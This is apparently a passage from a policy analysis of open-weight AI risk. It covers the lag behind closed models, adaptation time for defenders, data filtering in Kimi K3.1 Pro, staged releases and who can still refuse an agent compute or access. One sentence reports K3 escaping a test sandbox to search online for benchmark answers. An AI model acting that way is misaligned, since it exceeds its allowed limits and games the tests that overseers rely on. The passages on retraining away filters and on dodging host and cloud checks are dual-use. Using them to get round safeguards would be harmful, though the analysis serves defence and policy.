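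Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that a developer cannot make a model's training against hacking permanent once the weights are public. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi applies the same reasoning to regulation, arguing that a law that lets anyone publish any open model cannot also deal with catastrophic risks, however strictly it treats closed laboratories.

The outside risk may not yet be as great. The worst documented incidents of 2026 involved closed-weight models, although failures on open weights are much harder to detect. Computing power also matters more for some harms than for others. Hundreds of agents working for days, as in July, need a lot of hardware, and few holders of open weights could supply it. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon and help with mistakes in the laboratory needs very little. The shortage of hardware therefore offers almost no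 protection against that kind of misuse, which is where the critics' case is strongest.

Confinement inside laboratories still has some use. If agents elsewhere are dangerous and nobody can recall them, adding dangerous agents at OpenAI does not help. Well-controlled models could also help people find vulnerabilities, investigate attacks and do safety research, which would be a reason to want the most powerful developers to keep control of theirs even if others do not. This benefit depends on whether defenders can use the controlled models when they need them, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

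### Restrictions that drive users away

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face had to give a model large amounts of real evidence, including attack commands and code the agents had used. An attacker would send much the same text. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the closed models whose safeguards blocked this work.

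Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an attack. But it adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

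The case supports the fifth premise, but only for some restrictions. The commercial services blocked Hugging Face by filtering requests, not by limiting an agent's tools or network. A sandbox around OpenAI's test agents would not have affected Hugging Face's investigation. Customers feel pressure to switch because of restrictions they notice, so a developer can tighten its internal confinement without adding to that pressure.

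One company's experience is also weak evidence of how many customers would leave. Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, and it had the hardware and staff to run a large one during an emergency, which a small hospital under attack might lack. Developers can also reduce the pressure by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but they need to vet them before an attack because there is little time during one.

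When users do switch, the developer loses both their money and its ability to see what they are doing. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because the requests passed through its own service. If filters are so strict that ordinary security researchers leave, the developer can no longer see their work or the work of anyone who leaves for worse reasons.

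It is also uncertain whether open access helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Hugging Face's investigation partly supports Delangue, because an open-weight model helped the defender. But the investigation began after the agents had got in, so it doesn't resolve Papadatos's objection.

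### Harm prevented and harm postponed

The value of confinement has two parts, and the futility argument applies to only one of them.

The first kind of harm is what the developer's own copies would have done. If OpenAI's agents cannot reach Hugging Face, that attack does not happen, and the later release of an equally capable open-weight model does not change that. Someone else's agents may attack Hugging Face, but that would be an additional attack, which could have happened whether or not OpenAI confined its agents. Confinement *prevents* this kind of harm as long as it works and the developer maintains it.

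The developer's own copies include those it runs for customers. If a small business gives an agent too much access by mistake, a cautious default can stop the agent from deleting the business's files. As in most accidents, the business never wanted the harmful result, so it has no reason to look for an open-weight model that would delete them.

The second part is harm that other people would do with an equivalent model. If a closed-weight service refuses to help someone plan an attack, that person can wait for open weights of the same capability and try again. An operator who rejects the service's limits can also wait, then download an agent and run it without supervision. Confinement on its own can only postpone this harm until the open-weight model arrives, so the futility argument is correct for this part.

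Delaying harm can prevent it if people use the time to fix flaws. An agent that would have broken into a company through Artifactory in July cannot use the same flaw once the company has installed JFrog's fix. The second part of confinement's value therefore depends on how many such fixes defenders install before the weights come out.

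## How does the length of the lag change the answer?

A lag helps defenders only if they can finish preparing before it ends, so its length has to be compared with the time they need. For example, a seven-month lag is long enough if preparation takes six months, but not if it takes eighteen.

### A simple model

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose that closed-weight models reach a dangerous capability at time *t* and open-weight models reach it at *t* + *L*, where *L* is the lag. Defenders start work at *t* and need an *adaptation time* of *A* months to prepare for the capability. They are then exposed for

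max(0, *A* − *L*)

months.

| Lag | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months exposed | 15 months exposed |
| 7 months | Ready with 1 month to spare | 11 months exposed |
| 12 months | Ready with 6 months to spare | 6 months exposed |

Each extra month of lag removes a month of exposure until the lag is long enough for the defenders to be ready. Any lag beyond that gains them nothing. A government that stretched the lag from seven months to twelve would achieve little if *A* were six months, but it would cut the exposure almost in half, from eleven months to six, if *A* were eighteen.

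In the model, defenders start at *t*, but they may not know about the capability by then, or may not have access to the AI model that shows it. If they start *d* months late, the exposure becomes max(0, *A* + *d* − *L*). With a seven-month lag and six months of work, a two-month delay leaves them exposed for one month.

In the model, defenders are also either fully ready or not ready at all. If they instead remove half their remaining weaknesses every three months, the share left when the open-weight model arrives is 2^(−*L*/3), which is 50% after three months, 20% after seven and 6% after twelve. Each month of lag then helps, but less than the one before.

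### What a lag means in capability

One measure of capability is the length of task that agents can complete, in human working time. If that length doubles every *D* months, open-weight agents that lag the frontier by *L* months can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as long as frontier agents can. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. The table also includes a faster assumed doubling time of four months.

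| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| 7 months | 30% | 38% | 50% |
| 12 months | 13% | 19% | 30% |

So if the best closed-weight agents could handle tasks that take a person 40 hours, open-weight agents seven months behind would manage tasks of 12 to 20 hours. The measurements of task length are also rough. A larger token budget more than tripled one of the cybersecurity estimates mentioned earlier, an increase equal to as much as seven months of progress with a four-month doubling time.

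The same lag means a larger capability gap when the frontier moves faster. At the current rate, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds a rate of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and at that rate the gap would be 3.5 points.

These percentages measure how far open-weight agents trail the frontier, not how dangerous they are. If a serious attack takes 20 hours of skilled work, defenders need to know when open-weight agents will be able to complete tasks that long. By then closed-weight agents may be able to complete 60-hour tasks, but this helps only if somebody uses them for defence.

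### How long does adaptation take?

The best evidence on adaptation time comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that the project began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding unknown flaws. Participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month.

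Organisations that own their code could sometimes fix it quickly. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* describes Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes patches using a model already on sale. Its customers patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

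Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Anthropic or an outside security firm confirms that each flaw is real, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists before writing a report for the project's maintainers. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities and had another 827 still to report. Maintainers had fixed 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

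The Indian Express also gives an average of about two weeks to patch a serious bug, but this presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched. It would then leave out the other 455, some of them recent and some perhaps much harder to fix, so *A* may not be as short as the average suggests.

Later counts are less encouraging. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records on behalf of the security company VulnCheck. By early September, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had marked 202 of them as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 9 November, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months.

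Defenders had dealt with more of the findings after seven months than these figures imply (fewer than 1%). Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the 217 in the count, so the count evidently leaves out much of what the participants repaired in their own software. Anthropic also went more than three months without updating its public ledger, so recent fixes may be missing. In September, only 2,736 findings had reached the ledger. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so part of the delay comes before they are involved.

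But faster reporting would not necessarily help. VulnCheck notes that a newer Anthropic scanner leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. If findings arrive faster than people can check and fix them, the backlog grows and *A* has no definite end. A longer lag would then help little without more maintainers or better tools for writing and testing patches.

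Comparing these counts with the lag gives a rough test of the model. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, and Z.ai planned to publish its weights at the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began. Garrity's count came just over a week later, so it roughly measures how much open-source maintainers had done in the time available. Even if the true number of fixes was several times higher, most of the work remained. For this skill and this kind of software, *A* was longer than *L*.

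This exposure did not necessarily lead to a wave of attacks, because the number of attacks also depends on what attackers choose to do. GLM-5.3 was still much weaker at long attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, though some attacks go unnoticed.

Writing a patch is only part of adaptation, because users have to install it. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, warned in TechTarget that a published patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for an exploit. People who install the patch late can therefore be in more danger than before it was published. Barry Mainz of the security company Forescout thinks patching won't be enough and that organisations also need to contain intruders. Setting up that containment takes longer than updating a program.

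Reavis expected his industry to be "working pretty hard for the next year or two". This is only one expert's impression, but it suggests that eighteen months is a more realistic value of *A* than six for cybersecurity as a whole. Six months may be enough for a company that maintains its own software and has a large security team.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, which defenders should use to prepare. AISI also describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

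Toner was arguing against proposals to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. Although the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. A government trying to restrict that capability would have to monitor a growing number of people, and its efforts would become less effective over time.

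She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that real nuclear controls required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce.

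Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, so she sees value in keeping frontier models private for months or years. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner. In the model, delay increases *L* and a good forecast makes *d* negative. If defenders know three months in advance what is coming, a seven-month lag gives them ten months to prepare.

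Many of the preparations Toner suggests do not involve AI. For cybersecurity, they include teaching the operators of power grids and other infrastructure which attacks to expect, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the kind of work needed.

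People who want permanent restrictions can answer that one successful attack might kill millions, so defences that are ready a month late are not good enough. Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic and that the buffer might be too short. She replies that permanent restrictions would fail too, and would take away much of people's freedom. This is a strong argument against restrictions meant to last for decades, but a weak one against restrictions meant to last two years, some of which she says she favours.

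Rapid progress is a more serious difficulty. Toner says she does not like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. The same engineers and officials might have to prepare for all the threats at once, so preparing for each would take longer. She also worries that somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better scaffolds have already produced smaller gains of this kind. A large gain could end the buffer overnight, even if nobody published new weights.

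Toner's argument excludes the danger that AI systems themselves take control, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are. An earlier framework, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), gives more reason for hope. Its examples include loss of control to AI decision-makers, along with election manipulation and cyberterrorism. It divides adaptation into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Remedies such as backups and recovery plans can still reduce the harm when defences are late.

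### Which dangers can a lasting lead hold off?

Some dangers depend on the absolute level of a model's capability. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, that guidance remains just as useful when closed-weight models become ten times better. Toner calls this a fixed-capability problem. A longer lag postpones the problem for longer, but once the weights are released, protection depends on vaccines, screening and other defences.

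Other dangers depend on the balance between attack and defence. If a stronger closed-weight model finds a flaw first and users fix it, open-weight agents can't exploit it. A lead can protect people from these dangers for years, as long as defenders keep using it.

In the model, defenders have at any moment dealt with the weaknesses that closed-weight models could find *A* months ago. Attackers with open weights have the capability that closed-weight models had *L* months ago. If *L* is greater than *A*, defenders have already dealt with the weaknesses each new open-weight model can find. If *A* is greater, attackers can always exploit some weaknesses that defenders know about but have not yet fixed.

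If *A* is six months, AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months falls on both sides of this line, so a change of two months in either number could determine whether the protection lasts. If *A* is eighteen months, no lag in the range of current estimates would be enough, and defenders would gain more by working faster than by making the lag a month or two longer.

Some people expect large numbers of AI defenders to make up for slow patching. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and thinks it could therefore field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. But attackers can concentrate on the weakest system, while defenders have to protect all of them. More agents would find more flaws, but Glasswing has already found more than people can fix. The agents would help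 most if they also tested and installed patches, and organisations would have to trust them with that access.

Toner thinks a better model can defend against a weaker one "to some extent in some cases", and treats this as one use of the buffer, not as a reason to restrict access permanently. Evidence from 2026 supports her caution. A better model helped Mozilla because Mozilla could change its own code within weeks, but the stronger commercial models did not help Hugging Face in July.

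### Slowing the frontier

If leading developers slow down to make their models safer, they may also shorten the lag. Let us measure progress in months of work at full speed and suppose that the frontier continues at a fraction *s* of that speed. Open-weight developers start *L* months behind and carry on at full speed. They draw level after *T* months, when *sT* = *T* − *L*, so

*T* = *L* / (1 − *s*).

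If the lag is seven months and the frontier slows to half speed, other developers catch up in 14 months. They take 28 months if the frontier slows to three-quarters speed and seven months if it stops completely. In each case, the frontier has lost exactly seven months of progress by the time they catch up, so frontier developers can't gain more delay than the lead they started with.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar claim about countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Zilan Qian quotes him in the newsletter ChinaTalk as saying that the lead of US companies over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow down by more than that lead, he says, projects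 associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This gap is closely related to the lag between closed-weight and open-weight models, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. The two are not identical, since some Chinese developers keep their best models private.

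Amodei's limit is correct as arithmetic if the followers keep their speed when the leader slows down, but they may not be able to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers train on the outputs of American models, use methods others have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months late. The article puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

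That estimate starts from the computing power of leading American developers, who have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but copying model outputs appears to cut that lead by about half. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a similar estimate by Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without such copying. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence behind these figures is scarce, so they are more useful as a sign that copying matters than as a forecast.

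If followers slow to a fraction *u* of full speed because they have less to copy from the frontier, they catch up after *L* / (*u* − *s*) months, or never if *u* is no greater than *s*. With a seven-month lag and the frontier at half speed, followers at three-quarters speed would need 28 months, compared with 14 at full speed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Covering six months of progress in twelve implies a *u* of about one half. Followers that slow might never catch a frontier moving at half speed. The calculation is crude, because followers would probably move faster at first, while they still had unused American advances to copy, and slower later.

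How a slowdown affects defenders depends heavily on how much open-weight developers rely on this copying. Suppose the closed-weight frontier would reach a dangerous capability in month three and open-weight models would follow in month ten, giving defenders seven months to prepare using the closed-weight model. If frontier development slows to half speed, the frontier gets there in month six. If open-weight developers work independently, they still get there in month ten, so defenders have only four months to prepare and the slowdown has left them worse off. If open-weight developers depend entirely on copying, they get there in month thirteen, so defenders keep their seven months and the capability reaches everyone three months later.

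ChinaTalk also considers a policy in which companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. If companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap would probably stay the same or grow. The delay could help defenders if they received the model during the wait, as the Glasswing participants did. It would do less to reduce the risks inside the companies, whose own agents would be as capable as before.

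American companies are trying to stop the copying. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic claims that new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but doubts they will work for long. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that these measures and tighter limits on renting chips could widen the gap, now three to six months, to about nine months.

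A longer gap would give defenders more time, but lengthening it could have a drawback. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI researchers from copying outside models, partly because he thought copying could help a company catch up but rarely overtake. If American companies force other Chinese developers to become independent too, a slower frontier will no longer slow them down.

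Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none could say how far ahead would be enough. She argues that the demand for a larger lead comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements of its models, and could become a permanent excuse for avoiding regulation.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who names no figure, since a lead improves safety only if someone is willing to use it for safety work. But we can base a figure on how much time that work needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. If both are right, the present lead is just enough to provide one extra year, and two would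 require China's cooperation.

Slowing down may also be less risky for a country than these calculations suggest. Parrack thinks America's real advantage is computing power, and that the country could use up its lead of a few months and still do research faster than China afterwards. AI Futures Project likewise expects the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But any weights other developers published in the meantime would stay in circulation, however far ahead American companies later moved.

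## What control remains before and after publication?

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before publishing its weights. Until then, it can change what the model learns, make the model harder to retrain, limit early access to people it trusts, or cancel the release. After publication, only those who run something an agent needs can still refuse it: operators of websites that distribute weights, companies that host models or rent out machines, and owners of the systems on which agents act.

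### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI deliberately weakened one dangerous skill, hacking, in Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the text for a middle stage of training and from the reinforcement-learning environments, where the model practised tasks such as vulnerability research. Moonshot kept the material for general coding.

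Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures and gave both versions its own unpublished test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, so the measures doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

After Moonshot removed some of K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, the model was still much better at hacking than K3, the model it was built from. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. The new training would have raised that score by 57 percentage points, but the removal reduced the gain by only about a sixth, to 48 points.

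Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its figures are consistent with that aim. The unrestricted K3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7%, while the released version did not. But the differences are small, all the figures are Moonshot's own, and nobody had independently verified them when it announced the model.

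It is also unclear whether further training would restore the missing skill. An outsider could train the model on public text about vulnerabilities, which is plentiful. The practice environments are harder to replace because someone has to set up vulnerable programs and automatic checks for each exploit. The unrestricted version's score gives a rough idea of how much skill this work might recover.

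A developer can test this before release by retraining its own model as an attacker would. Such tests are rare. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from such a test.

### How well filtering survives further training

Moonshot removed the data late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of tokens of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterward.

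Researchers have had better results from filtering the data before pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which undoing such a filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards that developers add afterwards. O'Brien and other researchers filtered their data with less than 1% of the computing power that training needed, although their filter also removed many harmless documents.

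Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data is most durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

The best recent result is in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which trained small language models from scratch and treated medicine as the forbidden subject because it is harmless and easy to test. *DETER* first removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

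They tested the protection by training each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows how much text this took for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
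| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject throughout | 2.09 million | 20× |

A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty books, and about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. By a standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the retraining takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, which a single H100 processor can do in about a minute.

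The advantage did grow with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. If this trend continued, suppression might protect the largest models much better. But K3 has about 2,700 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, so relying on the trend would be risky. Predicting medical papers is also different from practising medicine. On medical knowledge questions, the two largest suppressed models still did worse than those that were only filtered, even after much longer retraining, which suggests that some protection lasted beyond the point measured in the table.

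Researchers disagree about how much filtering alone helps a model resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that lacks harmful information may still learn it quickly. Claims about defences are also hard to compare because teams tend to test their methods against different attacks. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) puts 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering.

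### Agents can work around missing knowledge

Filtering affects what a model can recall, but an agent can often look up what it needs on the web. Without web access, its user can still put a folder of documents on the same machine, much as researchers gave their model the relevant text in the earlier experiment on biological threats.

Hacking depends even less on memorised facts. An agent that has never read anything about security can still look for a flaw in a program by reading the code, guessing which inputs the programmer forgot to handle, writing a short test, running it and studying the error. These are all ordinary programming skills. An agent that can run code can also learn from its failed attempts, so it needs less prior knowledge than a chatbot that has to get the answer right the first time.

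This probably explains why K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking ability after Moonshot removed the relevant data. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material, and its figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Casper and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill that is closely tied to a useful one, and they give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an example. A programmer who fixes a vulnerability has to understand how it could be exploited. Removing every trace of the offensive skill would therefore probably make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs, which is work many customers want from it.

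Filtering looks more promising in biology, where general coding skill is a poorer substitute for specialist knowledge, but outsiders may still be able to supply the missing data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded certain viral genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites researchers who later trained Evo 2 on those genomes and improved some capabilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. They had no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filter had limited the model's capabilities.

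Data removal is still worth doing when it has few drawbacks. Most people will run K3.1 Pro without modifying it, and if one of their agents misbehaves, it will be somewhat worse at hacking than it could have been. Data removal does much less to stop someone who wants a hacking agent and is willing to retrain the model or choose another.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. During the first stage, the developer has all the controls of a closed-weight developer and can still decide not to publish.

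When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the delay was for safety evaluations and "security hardening". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai carried out the evaluations with security partners it had vetted. Axios reports that these partners could use the model only in controlled environments.

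Z.ai also used the announcement to help defenders. It opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found, including some in the Linux kernel. It rated over 1,000 of the listed flaws high or critical. It also offered to scan code for the maintainers of open-source projects. The weights then appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick.

It is unclear what the hardening changed. If Z.ai trained the model to refuse more requests, people with the weights could remove those refusals, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. The work with security partners may have had a more lasting effect, since any flaw fixed in those two weeks stayed fixed. But two weeks is very little time, given that open-source maintainers have needed months to work through the findings from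 Project Glasswing.

Moonshot's delays were about as long, at 11 days for K3 and 12 for K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI used the gap before K3's release to test its hacking skills. Forkast reports that they found its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot published the weights anyway. In August, after the weights were public, K3 drew attention for escaping a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online. A longer delay might not have revealed this behaviour, but if it had, Moonshot could still have changed the model or kept the weights private.

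Developers could, in principle, stop at a point between a hosted model and fully open weights. Casper and colleagues describe three ways:

- **Split deployment** puts part of the model on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's server. The agent then still needs the server for every step, but this makes it slower, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- **Hardware locking** makes the model run only on particular secure machines, which many users would not have.
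- **Encrypted models** work only with inputs that the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

All three would let a developer continue to refuse service, so they would preserve some control over an agent's tools and freedoms. They would also take away the independence that leads many people to choose open weights. A developer that used one of them permanently would not really have an open-weight model.

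### How much hardware does a copy need?

The cost of hardware restricts who can use a published model, at least for a while. The memory that the weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI publishes the weights in a 4-bit format and trained the model for that format, so users get the smaller size without the loss of quality that compression often causes.

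An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the 4-bit weights and 35 to hold an 8-bit version. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate implies a price of about $25,000 each, so 18 would cost $450,000. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends would cost $1.6 million if they were H100s. Newer processors have more memory, and eight Nvidia B300s with 288 gigabytes each have 2.3 terabytes in total, enough for the 4-bit weights and some working memory.

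Large companies, universities and governments can buy such machines, and everyone else can rent them. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, 64 of them would cost about $4,600 a day, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a well-funded criminal group. The user also needs software to coordinate the processors. Moonshot supplied some of it when it published parts of its own infrastructure with the weights, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

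The hardware barrier falls when smaller models can do the same things. GLM-5.3 came out about a month after K3's weights. If it has 700 billion parameters, as eWeek reports, it needs 350 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, a quarter of what K3 needs. Yet it seems to be better at developing exploits, although testers examined the two models under different conditions.

According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes to run. That would be about 2.5 bits per parameter, and such heavy compression probably makes the model less capable. Three H100s or a few expensive workstations could hold that version. To fit on a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes, a model of similar ability would have to be about one-seventh that size. Toner estimates that a capability can move from a computing cluster to a gaming computer within a couple of years, which would put such a model in 2028. One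 pair of models can't confirm her estimate, but hardware clearly delays access for much less time than a weights file lasts.

### Who can still refuse an agent something it needs?

Once the weights are public, four kinds of organisation can still intervene. They differ in what they can see and in how easily a user can do without them.

Model repositories such as Hugging Face see who uploads a model, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it, but not what people do with it. A repository can refuse to host a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or remove versions that people have modified for harmful purposes.

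Renaming makes it harder for a repository to find copies of a model it has removed, but Casper and colleagues describe methods that could help. Some reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, and others test statistically whether two models were trained independently. To use them for this purpose, the repository would have to be willing to check a huge number of files.

A user needs the repository only once, to download the weights. For K3, this takes about 31 hours over a 100-megabit connection and about three hours over a gigabit one. After that, changes to the repository don't affect the agent. In failed attempts to withdraw weights, other people soon shared copies elsewhere.

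**Inference hosts** run open-weight models for customers on their own machines. They have much more control than repositories because their customers' agents need them for every step. A host can log requests and use nearly all the other controls available to a closed-weight developer.

But a customer whose requests are blocked can take the same model and scaffold to a competing host within minutes, which is not possible when only one company has the weights. Some customers also choose a host because it promises not to store or read their data, and such a host is less likely to notice misuse.

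A developer can try to set conditions for hosts. noze reports that the licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies to pass a Z.ai security review before they use the model commercially, but only if they and their affiliates have had combined revenue of more than $10 billion in twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies but not small hosts, which may have weaker safeguards. Developers also have some informal influence. Before K3's release, Moonshot AI worked with inference partners on technical details, and it could also have asked them to agree on monitoring in return for early access.

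A user can run the model without an inference host by installing it on their own hardware or on machines rented from a cloud provider.

**Cloud providers** know who pays for the machines, how many processors the customer uses and for how long. They can see how much data the machines send and to which addresses. They usually can't read encrypted traffic, and would struggle to tell whether a group of processors is running K3 or a company's harmless research model. They can check a customer's identity before renting out a large cluster, block some or all network connections, and shut down machines after a complaint.

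Cutting off an agent's network access or machines directly limits what it can do, whichever model it runs on, but it is hard to know when to do so. A rule that required extra checks for anyone renting 64 accelerators would cover people who run K3 as Moonshot recommends, along with many ordinary businesses. It would miss someone who rents three H100s to run a compressed GLM-5.3, and orders of that size are far too common to investigate. Users can also avoid such checks by choosing a provider in another country, breaking into other people's machines, or buying their own hardware.

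**The operators of websites and networks that agents act on** can see only the requests they receive, the addresses those requests come from, the credentials they use and how fast they arrive. Operators rarely know whether a person or an agent sent a request, and almost never know which model was involved. They can restrict access to their own systems. An email company can suspend an account that sends thousands of messages, and a bank can require a phone call before it makes a large transfer. A company can limit each employee's account to the files that employee needs, so that an agent with a stolen password can reach fewer of them.

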